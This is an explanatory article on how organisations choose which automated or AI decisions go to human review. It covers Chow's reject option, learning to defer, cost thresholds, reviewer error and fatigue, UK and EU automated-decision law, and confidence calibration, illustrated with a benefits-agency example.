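# Choosing which AI decisions get human review: predictive signals and inputs to exclude

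## Sending some automated decisions to a person

In selective human review, a computer system carries out most of its decisions unaided, and a person checks the rest before they take effect. A lender can use it for loan applications, a hospital for readings of scans, and a software company for the actions of a program that edits live databases. Few organisations could check every decision, since they automated to avoid having a person read each file, and they need a way to choose which cases to review. That choice determines how many errors get through and how much of the reviewers' time is taken up by decisions that were already correct.

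The steps are much the same in every field. When a case arrives, the system proposes an automated decision, which is a decision or action it would carry out without a person unless something stops it. A routing rule, which may be a single threshold or a separate trained model, then checks the pre-decision signals, meaning the information available to the rule at that moment. The rule either lets the decision through or holds the case for human review, in which a person examines it and has the power to change the outcome. Later appeals are useful, but they are not human review in this sense because the decision has already taken effect.

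For example, a benefits agency's system might decide 10,000 claims a day. If its reviewers can handle 500 of them, its review budget is 5%, and the other 9,500 decisions go out without review.

A routing rule can make two kinds of mistake. It can let an error through, so that a family is wrongly refused and nobody at the agency notices, or it can send a correct decision to review, so that a reviewer spends half an hour confirming it. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, call the missed error an "audit risk" and the needless review an "audit cost". With any given set of signals, sending more cases to review means fewer missed errors but more needless reviews. Nobody knows which decisions are wrong when they are routed, so the rule has to use proxies for error.

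### The reject option

The idea dates from 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters printed on cheques. Poor printing and electrical noise could make one numeral look like another. Chow's paper, reprinted in IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), gave the machine one output for each character and an extra one for rejecting the character when the data were ambiguous. Chow assigned the highest penalty to a misreading, the lowest to a correct reading, and one in between to a reject. Penalties could also differ among misreadings, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Chow defined the best machine as the one with the lowest expected penalty.

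Chow, by then at IBM, returned to the problem in a 1970 paper that is also in the IEEE Press volume. Rejected characters now went to a rescan or to manual inspection, and the rule was now to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer fell below a threshold. If a correct reading carries no penalty, the machine should reject when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for a reject divided by the penalty for an error.

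Two results from the 1970 paper apply to any routing rule. First, rejecting always catches some readings that would have been correct, so avoiding one error usually takes more than one reject. If a machine knows the probabilities and chooses the likelier of two answers, its chance of error on any reading is at most one half, so at least half of the readings it rejects would have been right. Second, early rejects remove the most errors, and later ones remove fewer and fewer, so a designer who wants to eliminate the last few errors has to reject a great many correct readings.

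Machine-learning researchers later developed the reject option under the name selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a score for how far to trust each of its answers. It answers when the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, which for the agency is 95%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) instead starts by fixing the tolerable error rate among the answered cases, then maximizes coverage within that limit.

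An organisation might start from a price per review, a ceiling on errors, or a fixed share of cases to automate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which sends a case to a person when its expected loss exceeds a threshold, and that only the height of the threshold differs.

A case can have a high expected loss for different reasons. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity from novelty. A claim is ambiguous to the agency's system if its facts fit both a payment and a refusal. More training data may not help, because the form may lack the fact that would settle the claim. A claim is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, for example because it involves a kind of employment that did not exist when the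 agency built the system. The distinction matters for choosing signals because a system can assign high confidence to its decision on a novel claim.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's reject has a fixed price, and the 1970 paper does not follow the rejected character to the inspector's desk. Banerjee and colleagues go a step further and assume that the expert gets the case right. Actual reviewers make mistakes, and a review that replaces one error with another has achieved nothing. Counting the reviewer's errors gives the rule that a case is worth reviewing when

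(chance the system is wrong − chance the reviewer is wrong) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved a version of this for a cheap model that can hand cases to an expensive one. The best rule hands over a case exactly when the expected drop in error exceeds the cost of the second opinion. The argument does not require the second opinion to come from a machine, and the same comparison underlies learning to defer, in which a system learns when to pass cases to a particular expert.

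Suppose that a review costs the agency 20 euros, a wrong decision costs 400 euros, and reviewers reach the wrong answer in 2% of cases. If a claim has a 10% chance of error, review lowers that chance by 8 percentage points and saves an average of 32 euros, so it is worth the 20 euros. If the chance is 5%, review saves an average of only 12 euros and is not worth it. The break-even chance of error is 7%, which is Chow's ratio of costs (20 divided by 400, or 5%) plus the reviewers' 2% error rate.

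A claim just above the threshold is still almost 93% likely to be right, so reviewers working under a sensible rule will mostly see correct decisions. A low correction rate does not by itself show that the rule is bad.

All three inputs are estimates, and the 2% is especially doubtful. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that ranking cases by the system's own chance of error is enough if reviewers are equally reliable on every case. If reviewers are good at some kinds of case and poor at others, that ranking can send them the cases on which they do worse than the system. Their reliability can also change over time, and last year's figure then gives the wrong threshold for this year. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) analyses this situation. The rule also assumes that a review can alter what happens. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove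 that a reviewer's knowledge has no value for the decision when no finding the reviewer could make would change the action.

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested a simpler form of the cost rule, which leaves out reviewer error, on 47,837 requests to an IT help desk. The system had to send each ticket to one of eight queues. Gupta assigned illustrative costs of 0 to a correct route, 1 to human triage and 5 to a wrong route. With those costs, a ticket should go to a person unless the system has at least an 80% chance of being right. A conventional text classifier's raw score is only a rough guide to that chance, and the cut-off score that gave the lowest cost was 0.60. On tickets held back for testing, this cut-off reduced the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of wrongly routed tickets from 15.3% to 3.5%.

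Those figures imply that people triaged about 30% of the tickets, and that roughly six in ten of those would have gone to the right queue anyway. The saving was still 38% because a wrong route cost five times as much as a triage. Gupta also tested small language models that had seen at most 24 example tickets. The best of them was right less than half the time, and at the 80% threshold seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person, which shows that a cost rule can result in no automation at all.

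### When there are more cases than reviewers

Thirty per cent is six times the agency's budget. If 1,200 claims exceed the 7% threshold one day, the agency can only rank them and review the top 500. If the last claim selected has a 12% chance of error, the working threshold is 12%, and the agency is acting as though a review cost 40 euros. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe this equivalence in general terms, with a cap on the share of cases handed over amounting, under mild conditions, to some price per case. Since a review actually costs 20 euros, one more would gain the agency the other 20. On a day with only 300 claims above 7%, the agency should review those 300 and leave the remaining places empty.

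The outcome now depends on how well the rule ranks claims. Suppose the system is wrong on 4% of claims, or 400 a day, and the agency fills all 500 review places.

| How the agency picks the 500 | Errors among them | Errors let through | Correct decisions reviewed | Daily gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 380 | 480 | −6,000 euros |
| By a rule whose picks are wrong 20% of the time | 100 | 300 | 400 | 26,000 euros |
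| By a perfect ordering | 400 | 0 | 100 | 146,000 euros |

Checking claims at random loses money here because the average claim has a 4% chance of error, below the break-even point of 7%. Random samples are still useful for measuring how often the system is wrong. Rabanser and Papernot use the perfect ordering as their benchmark, in which the rule accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. Real rules fall short of it, partly because some outcomes can't be predicted from the file.

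Rules for choosing which AI answers a person reviews can miss most of the errors that a model makes with confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests such rules on language models that answer financial questions. When 20% of answers could be reviewed, rules that used only the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of the confident errors. Picking answers at random would catch about 20%. Rules that used the model's internal activity caught 26% to 40%.

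Some files take ten minutes to review and others take a morning, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows the review cap to be set in reviewer-hours instead of cases. Its objective also counts the loss that remains after review, including loss from reviewers' mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats the reviewers as a queue, which stays stable only while cases arrive more slowly than reviewers can clear them. If the agency's rule sends 600 claims a day to reviewers who can clear 500, then 2,000 claimants will be waiting after 20 working days, and clearing that backlog alone would take four days.

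### Review as a safeguard and review as a burden

Review usually affects the claimant, although so far this section has treated it only as a burden on the agency. If the system proposes to refuse a claim and the rule holds the refusal for a caseworker to check, the claimant may wait a day longer but has a chance of avoiding a wrong refusal. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends a similar safeguard, in which a hiring decision goes to a person when a detector (an automated check that flags suspicious cases) marks it as possibly biased, because automatic action on a false alarm would harm the candidates the check is meant to protect.

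Now suppose the system proposes to pay, and the rule holds the payment so that an investigator can look for fraud. The claimant has to produce bank statements, answer questions and manage without the money in the meantime. A needless review therefore costs far more than the agency's 20 euros, and most of the extra cost falls on the claimant.

Reviews that protect claimants and reviews that scrutinize them can run on the same software with the same scores, so counts of reviews are hard to interpret. If the agency reviews one ethnic group's claims twice as often as another's, that group is getting either twice the protection or twice the scrutiny. Whether the rule for selecting claims is fair depends on which it is, and a single review can involve both.

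### Signals and disputed inputs

Four signals are available before a decision takes effect. Model confidence is the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Disagreement between detectors or models means that they return different answers for the same case. Evidence consistency is how far the separate pieces of evidence in a case, such as a payslip and a tax record, support the same conclusion. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the effects of a decision can be undone, and by whom. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the tools of AI agents into five classes by reversibility.

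Three other kinds of input are disputed. Post hoc outcomes, such as a successful appeal, are recorded only after the decision, so a rule that relies on them will perform better in testing than it can in use. Manual judgements, such as a caseworker's impression or a past reviewer's verdict, may contain information found in no other field, but may also reflect the writer's habits and prejudices. Protected attributes are traits, such as ethnicity, sex or disability, for which the law restricts different treatment. The design in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* allows their use in auditing decisions but not in scoring candidates.

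## What it means for a decision to need review

To train a routing rule, an agency has to mark which of its past decisions needed review, and "needed review" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the system was wrong, that a reviewer would have done better than the system, that a reviewer would have disagreed with the system, or that the law or the seriousness of the decision called for a person regardless of the scores. In an easy case these coincide. For example, if the system misreads a payslip and refuses a claim, a caseworker who opens the file will correctly disagree with the refusal.

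A decision can turn out wrong without having needed review if the outcome depends on an event that nobody could foresee. Suppose the benefits agency also offers retraining courses to people who would otherwise stay unemployed. Its system refuses a place to a 52-year-old warehouse worker because nine in ten people with the same record find a job within six months. Two months later the region's largest employer closes without warning, and after a year the worker still has no job. Judged by its outcome, the refusal was wrong. But a caseworker reading the same file could not have known about the closure and would also have refused, so review would have cost 20 euros without changing the decision.

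Another caseworker, who believes that everyone over 50 should retrain, would have disagreed with the system and been right by luck. But among 100 workers with the same record, the system wrongly refuses 10, while this caseworker would give places to 90 who did not need them.

| What "needs review" means | What the routing rule has to estimate | Did the refusal need review? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is wrong | The system's chance of error | Yes, though nobody could tell at the time |
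| A reviewer would do better | The system's chance of error minus the reviewer's | No |
| A reviewer would disagree | The chance that the reviewer picks another answer | It depends on the caseworker |
| The law or the stakes require a person | Nothing, since the type of decision settles it | Yes, if the agency must reserve such refusals for a person |

A review can change the result only when the reviewer disagrees with the system. If a decision has two possible answers, one side of every disagreement is right. Suppose caseworkers disagree with 10% of refusals and are right in six out of ten of those disagreements. Review then corrects an error in 6% of refusals and introduces one in 4%, so the error rate falls by 2 percentage points. If the caseworkers were right every time, it would fall by 10. An agency that wants fewer errors therefore needs to know where reviewers would do better than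 the system, which is why the cost rule subtracts the reviewer's chance of error from the system's.

### Training the rule on the reviewer's errors

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer for this purpose. Learning to defer replaces the fixed price of Chow's reject option with the loss from the reviewer's own mistakes, so that training minimizes

system's loss on the cases it keeps + reviewer's loss on the cases it hands over.

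Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to the reject option when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. The two differ when reviewers are better at some cases than others. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer and often misses melanomas without pigment. A reject option would send every suspected case of these melanomas to a doctor. But if the doctor misses even more of them than the model, the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. It should also hand over more cases of any illness the doctor knows well, including some on which the model is fairly confident.

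The simplest version sets two cut-offs on the model's score and hands every case in between to a person. It treats two cases with the same score alike, even if the doctor is good at one and poor at the other, so a second version lets the routing rule use the details of the case. Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated reviewers, because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and to evaluate. One reviewer was accurate, one was strongly biased and one was inconsistent. Handing over cases made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even with the flawed reviewers.

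*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors with a neural network at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. Several doctors graded each test photograph independently, and a group of doctors then agreed on a final grade, which was used as the correct answer. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%. Although these averages alone would favor automating every case, the doctors were less likely to err than the network on about 5% of the photographs. The best division of work between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because the doctors' freed time went to extra opinions on the remaining photographs.

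A hospital does not know these error rates in advance, so Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks, one to predict the first network's errors and one to predict the doctors'. Ranking photographs by the difference between the two predictions gave better results than full automation, doctors alone or ranking by the first network's uncertainty. It also identified a group containing 44% of the photographs on which the first network made no errors, compared with 35% when ranking by uncertainty alone. Ranking by the true difference did much better still, so most of the possible improvement would come from better predictions. The network that predicted doctors' errors was trained on whether the doctors disagreed with one another, so it can miss cases where they agree and are all wrong.

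Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained the model and the routing rule together. They proved that the rule that makes the fewest errors hands a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's most likely answer. Training requires each past case's file, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Their method adds "hand over" to the model's possible answers and rewards that choice only on cases where the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this training produces the rule with the fewest errors.

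Mozannar and Sontag agree that separate error estimates, as in Raghu and colleagues' approach, lead to the same rule under those ideal conditions. But they object that this approach can fall short when the model is too simple to handle every case. Suppose claims fall into a large group, which reviewers judge perfectly, and a small group, which a simple model could learn. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may do poorly on both, whereas one trained alongside the reviewers can specialize in the small group and leave the large one to them. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive-language detection and chest X-rays, using synthetic experts in some of the tests.

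### Why predicted disagreement can mislead

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) compared asking for human input where people were predicted to disagree with the system with asking where a human opinion would most improve the final prediction. The study used up to 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. The aim was to predict each paper's average reviewer score, mostly on a scale of 1 to 10. Language models scored every paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of its evidence, and each strategy determined which few aspects to ask a human about.

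No reviewer answered any questions for the study. The human signals came from existing reviews, from which a language model extracted a score for each aspect. Tan and colleagues then calculated, for each aspect, the part of the human score that the AI scores could not predict. In their simplest model, the value of asking about one aspect is

(predictive relevance of the unexplained part)² × variance of the unexplained part.

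Predictive relevance is the weight of the unexplained part in a forecast of the final score. The formula comes from minimizing the squared error of that forecast, so the best aspects to ask about are those that explain the most variation in final scores beyond what the AI scores explain.

The formula shows that the size of a disagreement can be a misleading guide to whether a decision needs review. Suppose a model rates every paper's clarity exactly 0.2 higher than reviewers do. The disagreement is large but predictable, so an analyst can subtract 0.2 without asking a reviewer. Now suppose the model gives almost every paper 0.7 for evidence, while reviewers' scores range from 0.2 to 0.95. The gap is small on many papers, but the model's score barely helps predict the reviewer's, so asking a reviewer is worthwhile if evidence affects the final score.

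Tan and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly for a final score, the error was about 1.87 points. The model also recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model fitted to its aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.70. Adding human signals on the three most valuable aspects reduced it to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human signals on all ten. The three-aspect forecast could be slightly more accurate because it also used the AI scores. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other two language models, the three-aspect error was within 0.004 and 0.013, respectively, of the error for all ten.

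Choosing aspects by predicted disagreement did clearly worse than the formula, with an error 0.08 to 0.14 higher for two aspects. Choosing by relevance alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 set-ups, so an aspect can matter a great deal to the final score and still not be worth asking about.

These results probably overstate how well all the methods perform, because the human signals came from the same reviews whose scores the forecasts had to match. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that used one reviewer's text to predict the other reviewers' average score. In that test, three aspects gave 89% to 95% of the improvement from adding all ten human signals to the AI scores, compared with 94% to 98% in the main test.

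A larger limitation for a routing rule is that the study tested how to choose aspects within a paper, not which papers a person should read. Its formula picked the same three aspects every time (evidence, originality and significance). A fixed list of those three did equally well, and versions that adapted the choice to each paper did slightly worse. The study also measured success against the reviewers' average opinion, so it could not detect cases where the reviewers were wrong and the AI was right. It is good evidence against equating disagreement with value, but it does not show that case-by-case routing works.

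The formula never selected ethics at the budgets tested. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human signal hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that a person must always assess aspects like ethics. Doing so added one question per paper and changed the error by at most 0.0071. This is a small example of a decision that needs human review because of its stakes, even when a statistical rule would not select it.

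### When reviewers do not correct errors

All of these methods depend on reviewers correcting at least some of the system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight and argued that most research contradicts this assumption. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little independent checking. People overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. In studies Green cites, the bias persisted after training and instructions to verify the output, and explaining a system's advice sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

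Reviewers can also overrule a system that is right. American judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. They often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But Green also notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The research in the survey dates from 2021 or earlier, so it can't establish how well people check today's language models.

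A caseworker who approves everything has the same error rate as the system, so each review costs the agency 20 euros and gains nothing. One who overrides correct decisions too often makes matters worse. An agency can answer Green's objection by measuring reviewers' accuracy on each kind of case and using the results in the routing rule. If caseworkers are no better than the system on self-employment claims, the rule should stop sending them those claims until their training or working methods improve. Green asks for much the same evidence, and argues that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it may use an algorithm.

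The measurement has to match working conditions. Raghu and colleagues' doctors graded the photographs without seeing the network's answer, so their error rates don't reflect automation bias. The agency could instead take some claims whose correct answer it already knows, attach a wrong proposal from the system, and mix them into the daily reviews to see how many the caseworkers correct. It could also record the reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's reasoning, as Tan and colleagues suggest.

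Better measurement does not answer Green's further criticism that oversight lets an agency keep a faulty system and blame its front-line staff for the results. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. No rule for choosing which cases to review makes such a system acceptable. If an agency finds that a large share of its decisions would benefit from review, it may need to improve or abandon the system more than it needs a better way of choosing cases.

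### Reviewers who tire, queue or lack information

A single accuracy figure for each reviewer is also too crude, because accuracy can change over a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the error rate of the agency's caseworkers rose from 2% to 6% over a morning, the break-even chance of error would rise from 7% to 11%. A claim with a 9% chance of error would then be worth reviewing at nine o'clock but not at noon.

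The method in the drift study gives the routing rule the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, so the rule can leave more cases to the AI when that record gets worse. This produced more accurate results than a version that ignored time, but only with simulated reviewers, some of whose changes in accuracy were based on real people's. In practice the record has gaps, because it can cover only cases that the system sent to the reviewer and whose answers somebody later checked.

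Workload affects which decisions should go to review, even if reviewers never tire. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) proved in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the best rule hands over a case when the expected cost of the system's error exceeds the full cost of adding the case to the queue. That cost includes the review itself and the extra waiting for every later case, so the right threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting. In tests on question-answering tasks, accounting for the queue mattered most when reviewers were slow.

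Saketos and colleagues' system also has to learn how accurate it is at each level of confidence, and it gets the correct answer only after a review. If its estimate for one level is too high early on, it may stop sending those cases to reviewers, and the estimate will never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using deliberately pessimistic estimates until enough reviews have come back. However, they assume that reviewers are always right, and the drift study does not account for queues, while an agency can have both tired caseworkers who make mistakes and a growing backlog.

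A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what is in the file. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses both the reviewer and the information to obtain for that reviewer. Suppose a generalist is wrong on 10% of some type of claim, with or without bank statements, while a fraud specialist is wrong on 15% without them and 4% with them. If the agency treats the cost of obtaining the statements as equal to 2 percentage points of error, and both reviewers cost the same, it should choose the specialist with statements, for a total of 6%. If it had compared the two reviewers only without statements, it would have chosen the generalist. Whether a claim needs review can therefore depend on what information the agency is willing to obtain before the review.

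### When the law requires a person

Legal rules on automated decisions depend on the type of decision and its effect on people, not on the system's chance of error. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Until February 2026, the UK used nearly the same wording, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces in *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*.

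The EU text may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop that rewrite. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they still had to negotiate the final law with the other EU institutions, so the existing Article 22 remained in force at that point.

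The UK has taken a more permissive approach. Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The current text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, works as follows:

- Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.
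- Article 22B restricts solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They require either explicit consent or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest.
- Article 22C allows other solely automated significant decisions, provided that people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
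- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Article 22B also prohibits solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes the law approves in advance.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets these articles in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For human involvement to be meaningful, a suitably trained person should consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the decision. This review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision. The ICO adds that occasional spot-checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions still have no human involvement.

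An organisation that reviews only some decisions is therefore still subject to these rules. If the agency properly reviews 500 of its 10,000 daily claims, the other 9,500 remain solely automated, and the agency must still give those claimants the safeguards in Article 22C. They can request human intervention, but it will often come too late to count as human review. If a type of claim relies on health data and meets none of the conditions in Article 22B, a person must be meaningfully involved in every such claim, even when the system is almost certainly right.

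Many organisations may not know which of their decisions fall under the rules. The ICO spoke to 30 employers and found that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

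A reviewer can meet all of the ICO's criteria and still be less accurate than the system. The legal requirement also gives people a chance to explain their circumstances and contest a decision, among other purposes, so a low expected gain in accuracy doesn't justify skipping it. The agency should set aside places for cases that legally require human review before it ranks the rest. If 200 of a day's claims require it, 300 of the agency's 500 places remain for claims on which caseworkers are likely to improve on the system.

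## Model confidence

After the agency sets aside places for claims that legally require a person, it has to rank the rest. Most routing rules start with the system's own confidence, which is easy to obtain because a classifier computes it along with each answer. But confidence estimates only the system's chance of error, and the cost rule also requires the reviewer's.

### Three scores from one prediction

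Suppose the agency's system can pay a claim, refuse it or ask for more documents, and for one claim it gives these answers probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses the same numbers in an audit of decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Three common scores summarize a prediction like this.

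| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | The largest probability | 0.896 |
| Margin | The largest minus the second largest, 0.896 − 0.061 | 0.835 |
| Entropy | The sum of −p × ln p over the answers, 0.098 + 0.171 + 0.135 | 0.404 |

High values of the first two mean that the system is confident. Entropy instead rises with uncertainty, from 0 when the system is certain to 1.099 (ln 3) when all three answers are equally likely.

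Top-class probability, margin and entropy rank cases in the same order when there are only two possible answers, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, a claim with probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has the same top-class probability as one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first claim is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.25), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.040 against 0.693).

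The choice among the three scores may matter little in practice. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) tested a model that judges whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's average F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.825 on all 44,597 examples. Withholding the least certain 10% raised the average to between 0.862 and 0.863, whichever score was used to select them.

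A more practical danger is that a field labelled "confidence" may not contain what its user expects. Delaunay found that Ollama, a program for running models on local computers, changed its confidence formula between two versions. For the claim above, the older version would report an entropy-based score of 0.632, and the newer one would report a rescaled top-class probability of 0.844. An agency that reviewed every claim scoring below 0.7 would have reviewed this one before the update but not after it, although the model had not changed.

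The field can also be misleading when several answers lead to the same decision. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.40 to payment, 0.30 to refusal because of income and 0.30 to refusal because of residence. Refusal has a total probability of 0.60, but the newer formula uses only the 0.40 and reports a confidence of 0.10. When Delaunay merged answers that led to the same decision, the field was worse than the merged probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones for all seven decision models tested.

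### Testing and repairing calibration

A confidence of 90% is calibrated if the system is right on about 90% of the claims that receive it. To test this, the agency needs claims that it did not use for training and whose correct answers it knows. It groups them by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error.

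Suppose a system has an average confidence of 97% on 700 of 1,000 test claims and is right on 95% of them. On the other 300, its average confidence is 80% and it is right on 70%. The gaps are 2 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. This figure is unreliable when the test set is small. Delaunay used 300 cases per benchmark and ten confidence groups. The two lowest errors on one benchmark were 0.024 and 0.029, and differences that small were within sampling error.

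The Brier score is calculated without grouping predictions. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and the truth, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The example claim scores 0.016 if paying it is correct and 1.686 if refusing it is correct, so a confident mistake raises the score sharply. A low score requires both calibration and an ability to tell cases apart.

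If the test shows that the system is overconfident, the agency can correct the scores without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of each probability by a constant, called the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the example's 0.896 to 0.676. The agency picks the temperature that best fits the known answers. Platt scaling fits a curve with a slope and an offset, so it can also correct a system that favours one answer. Both methods need held-out cases, because a model's confidence on its training cases is usually too high. Delaunay divided the cases into five parts and corrected each part with a curve fitted to the other four, so every case was used for both fitting and testing.

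Calibration can improve while accuracy stays the same. Chandrasekaran trained the sentence model for one more round with data that included 323 difficult examples. Its F1 on the test set barely changed, from 0.8254 to 0.8252, but its error rate at confidence levels of 85% and above fell from 5.58% to 4.85%.

### Calibration and ranking

Two hypothetical versions of the agency's system are each wrong on 4% of claims. Version A gives 60% confidence to every claim it gets right and 55% to every claim it gets wrong, so it is badly calibrated. Version B gives every claim 96%, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Suppose the same reviewers as before check the day's 500 least confident claims. With A's scores, those 500 include all 400 errors, and the agency gains 146,000 euros. B's scores are all equal, so the agency has to pick claims at random and loses 6,000 euros.

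The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Recalibration on past claims would turn A's two scores into 100% and 0%. It could not help B, because rescaling cannot separate claims with identical scores.

The agency needs a good ranking of claims by their chance of error when it has more doubtful claims than its reviewers can check. On a quiet day, it needs an accurate estimate of each claim's chance of error to decide whether that chance exceeds the 7% break-even point.

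### From a target error rate to a threshold

Suppose the agency wants at most 2% of unreviewed decisions to contain errors. It tries several thresholds on 5,000 claims with known answers.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Claims decided without review | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 3,800 | 49 | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 4,400 | 88 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 4,800 | 144 | 3.0% |
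| No threshold | 5,000 | 200 | 4.0% |

A threshold of 0.90 meets the target and sends 12% of claims to reviewers. At 10,000 claims a day, that is 1,200 reviews, but the agency has capacity for only 500. It must hire more reviewers, improve the system or accept an error rate of nearly 3%.

The table's estimates are also less certain than they look. With 88 errors in 4,400 claims, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.4%, so a threshold that only just passes on the test claims may well fail on next month's.

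### An escalation rule with a guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold in a way that allows for this uncertainty. They compare each new case with past cases whose answers are known, and their guarantee holds even if the underlying model is poor, although a poor model will send more cases to people. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, developed a conformal method for yes-or-no decisions that keeps learning from its reviewers. It works as follows:

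1. **Correct the model.** A statistical model learns from past reviews where people's answers differ from the AI's, and adjusts the AI's probabilities on similar cases. Confidence is the larger of the two adjusted probabilities.
2. **Score the past reviews.** A past case scores 0 if the model's answer matches the reviewer's. Otherwise its score is the model's confidence, so a mistake made with 95% confidence scores 0.95. To keep the test fair, the method trains several copies of the model, each without some of the reviewed cases, and scores those cases with the copy that never saw them.
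3. **Weight the scores.** Reviewed cases are not typical, because a rule selected them. If the rule sent every self-employment claim to a person but only one in ten pension claims, each reviewed pension claim should count ten times as much.
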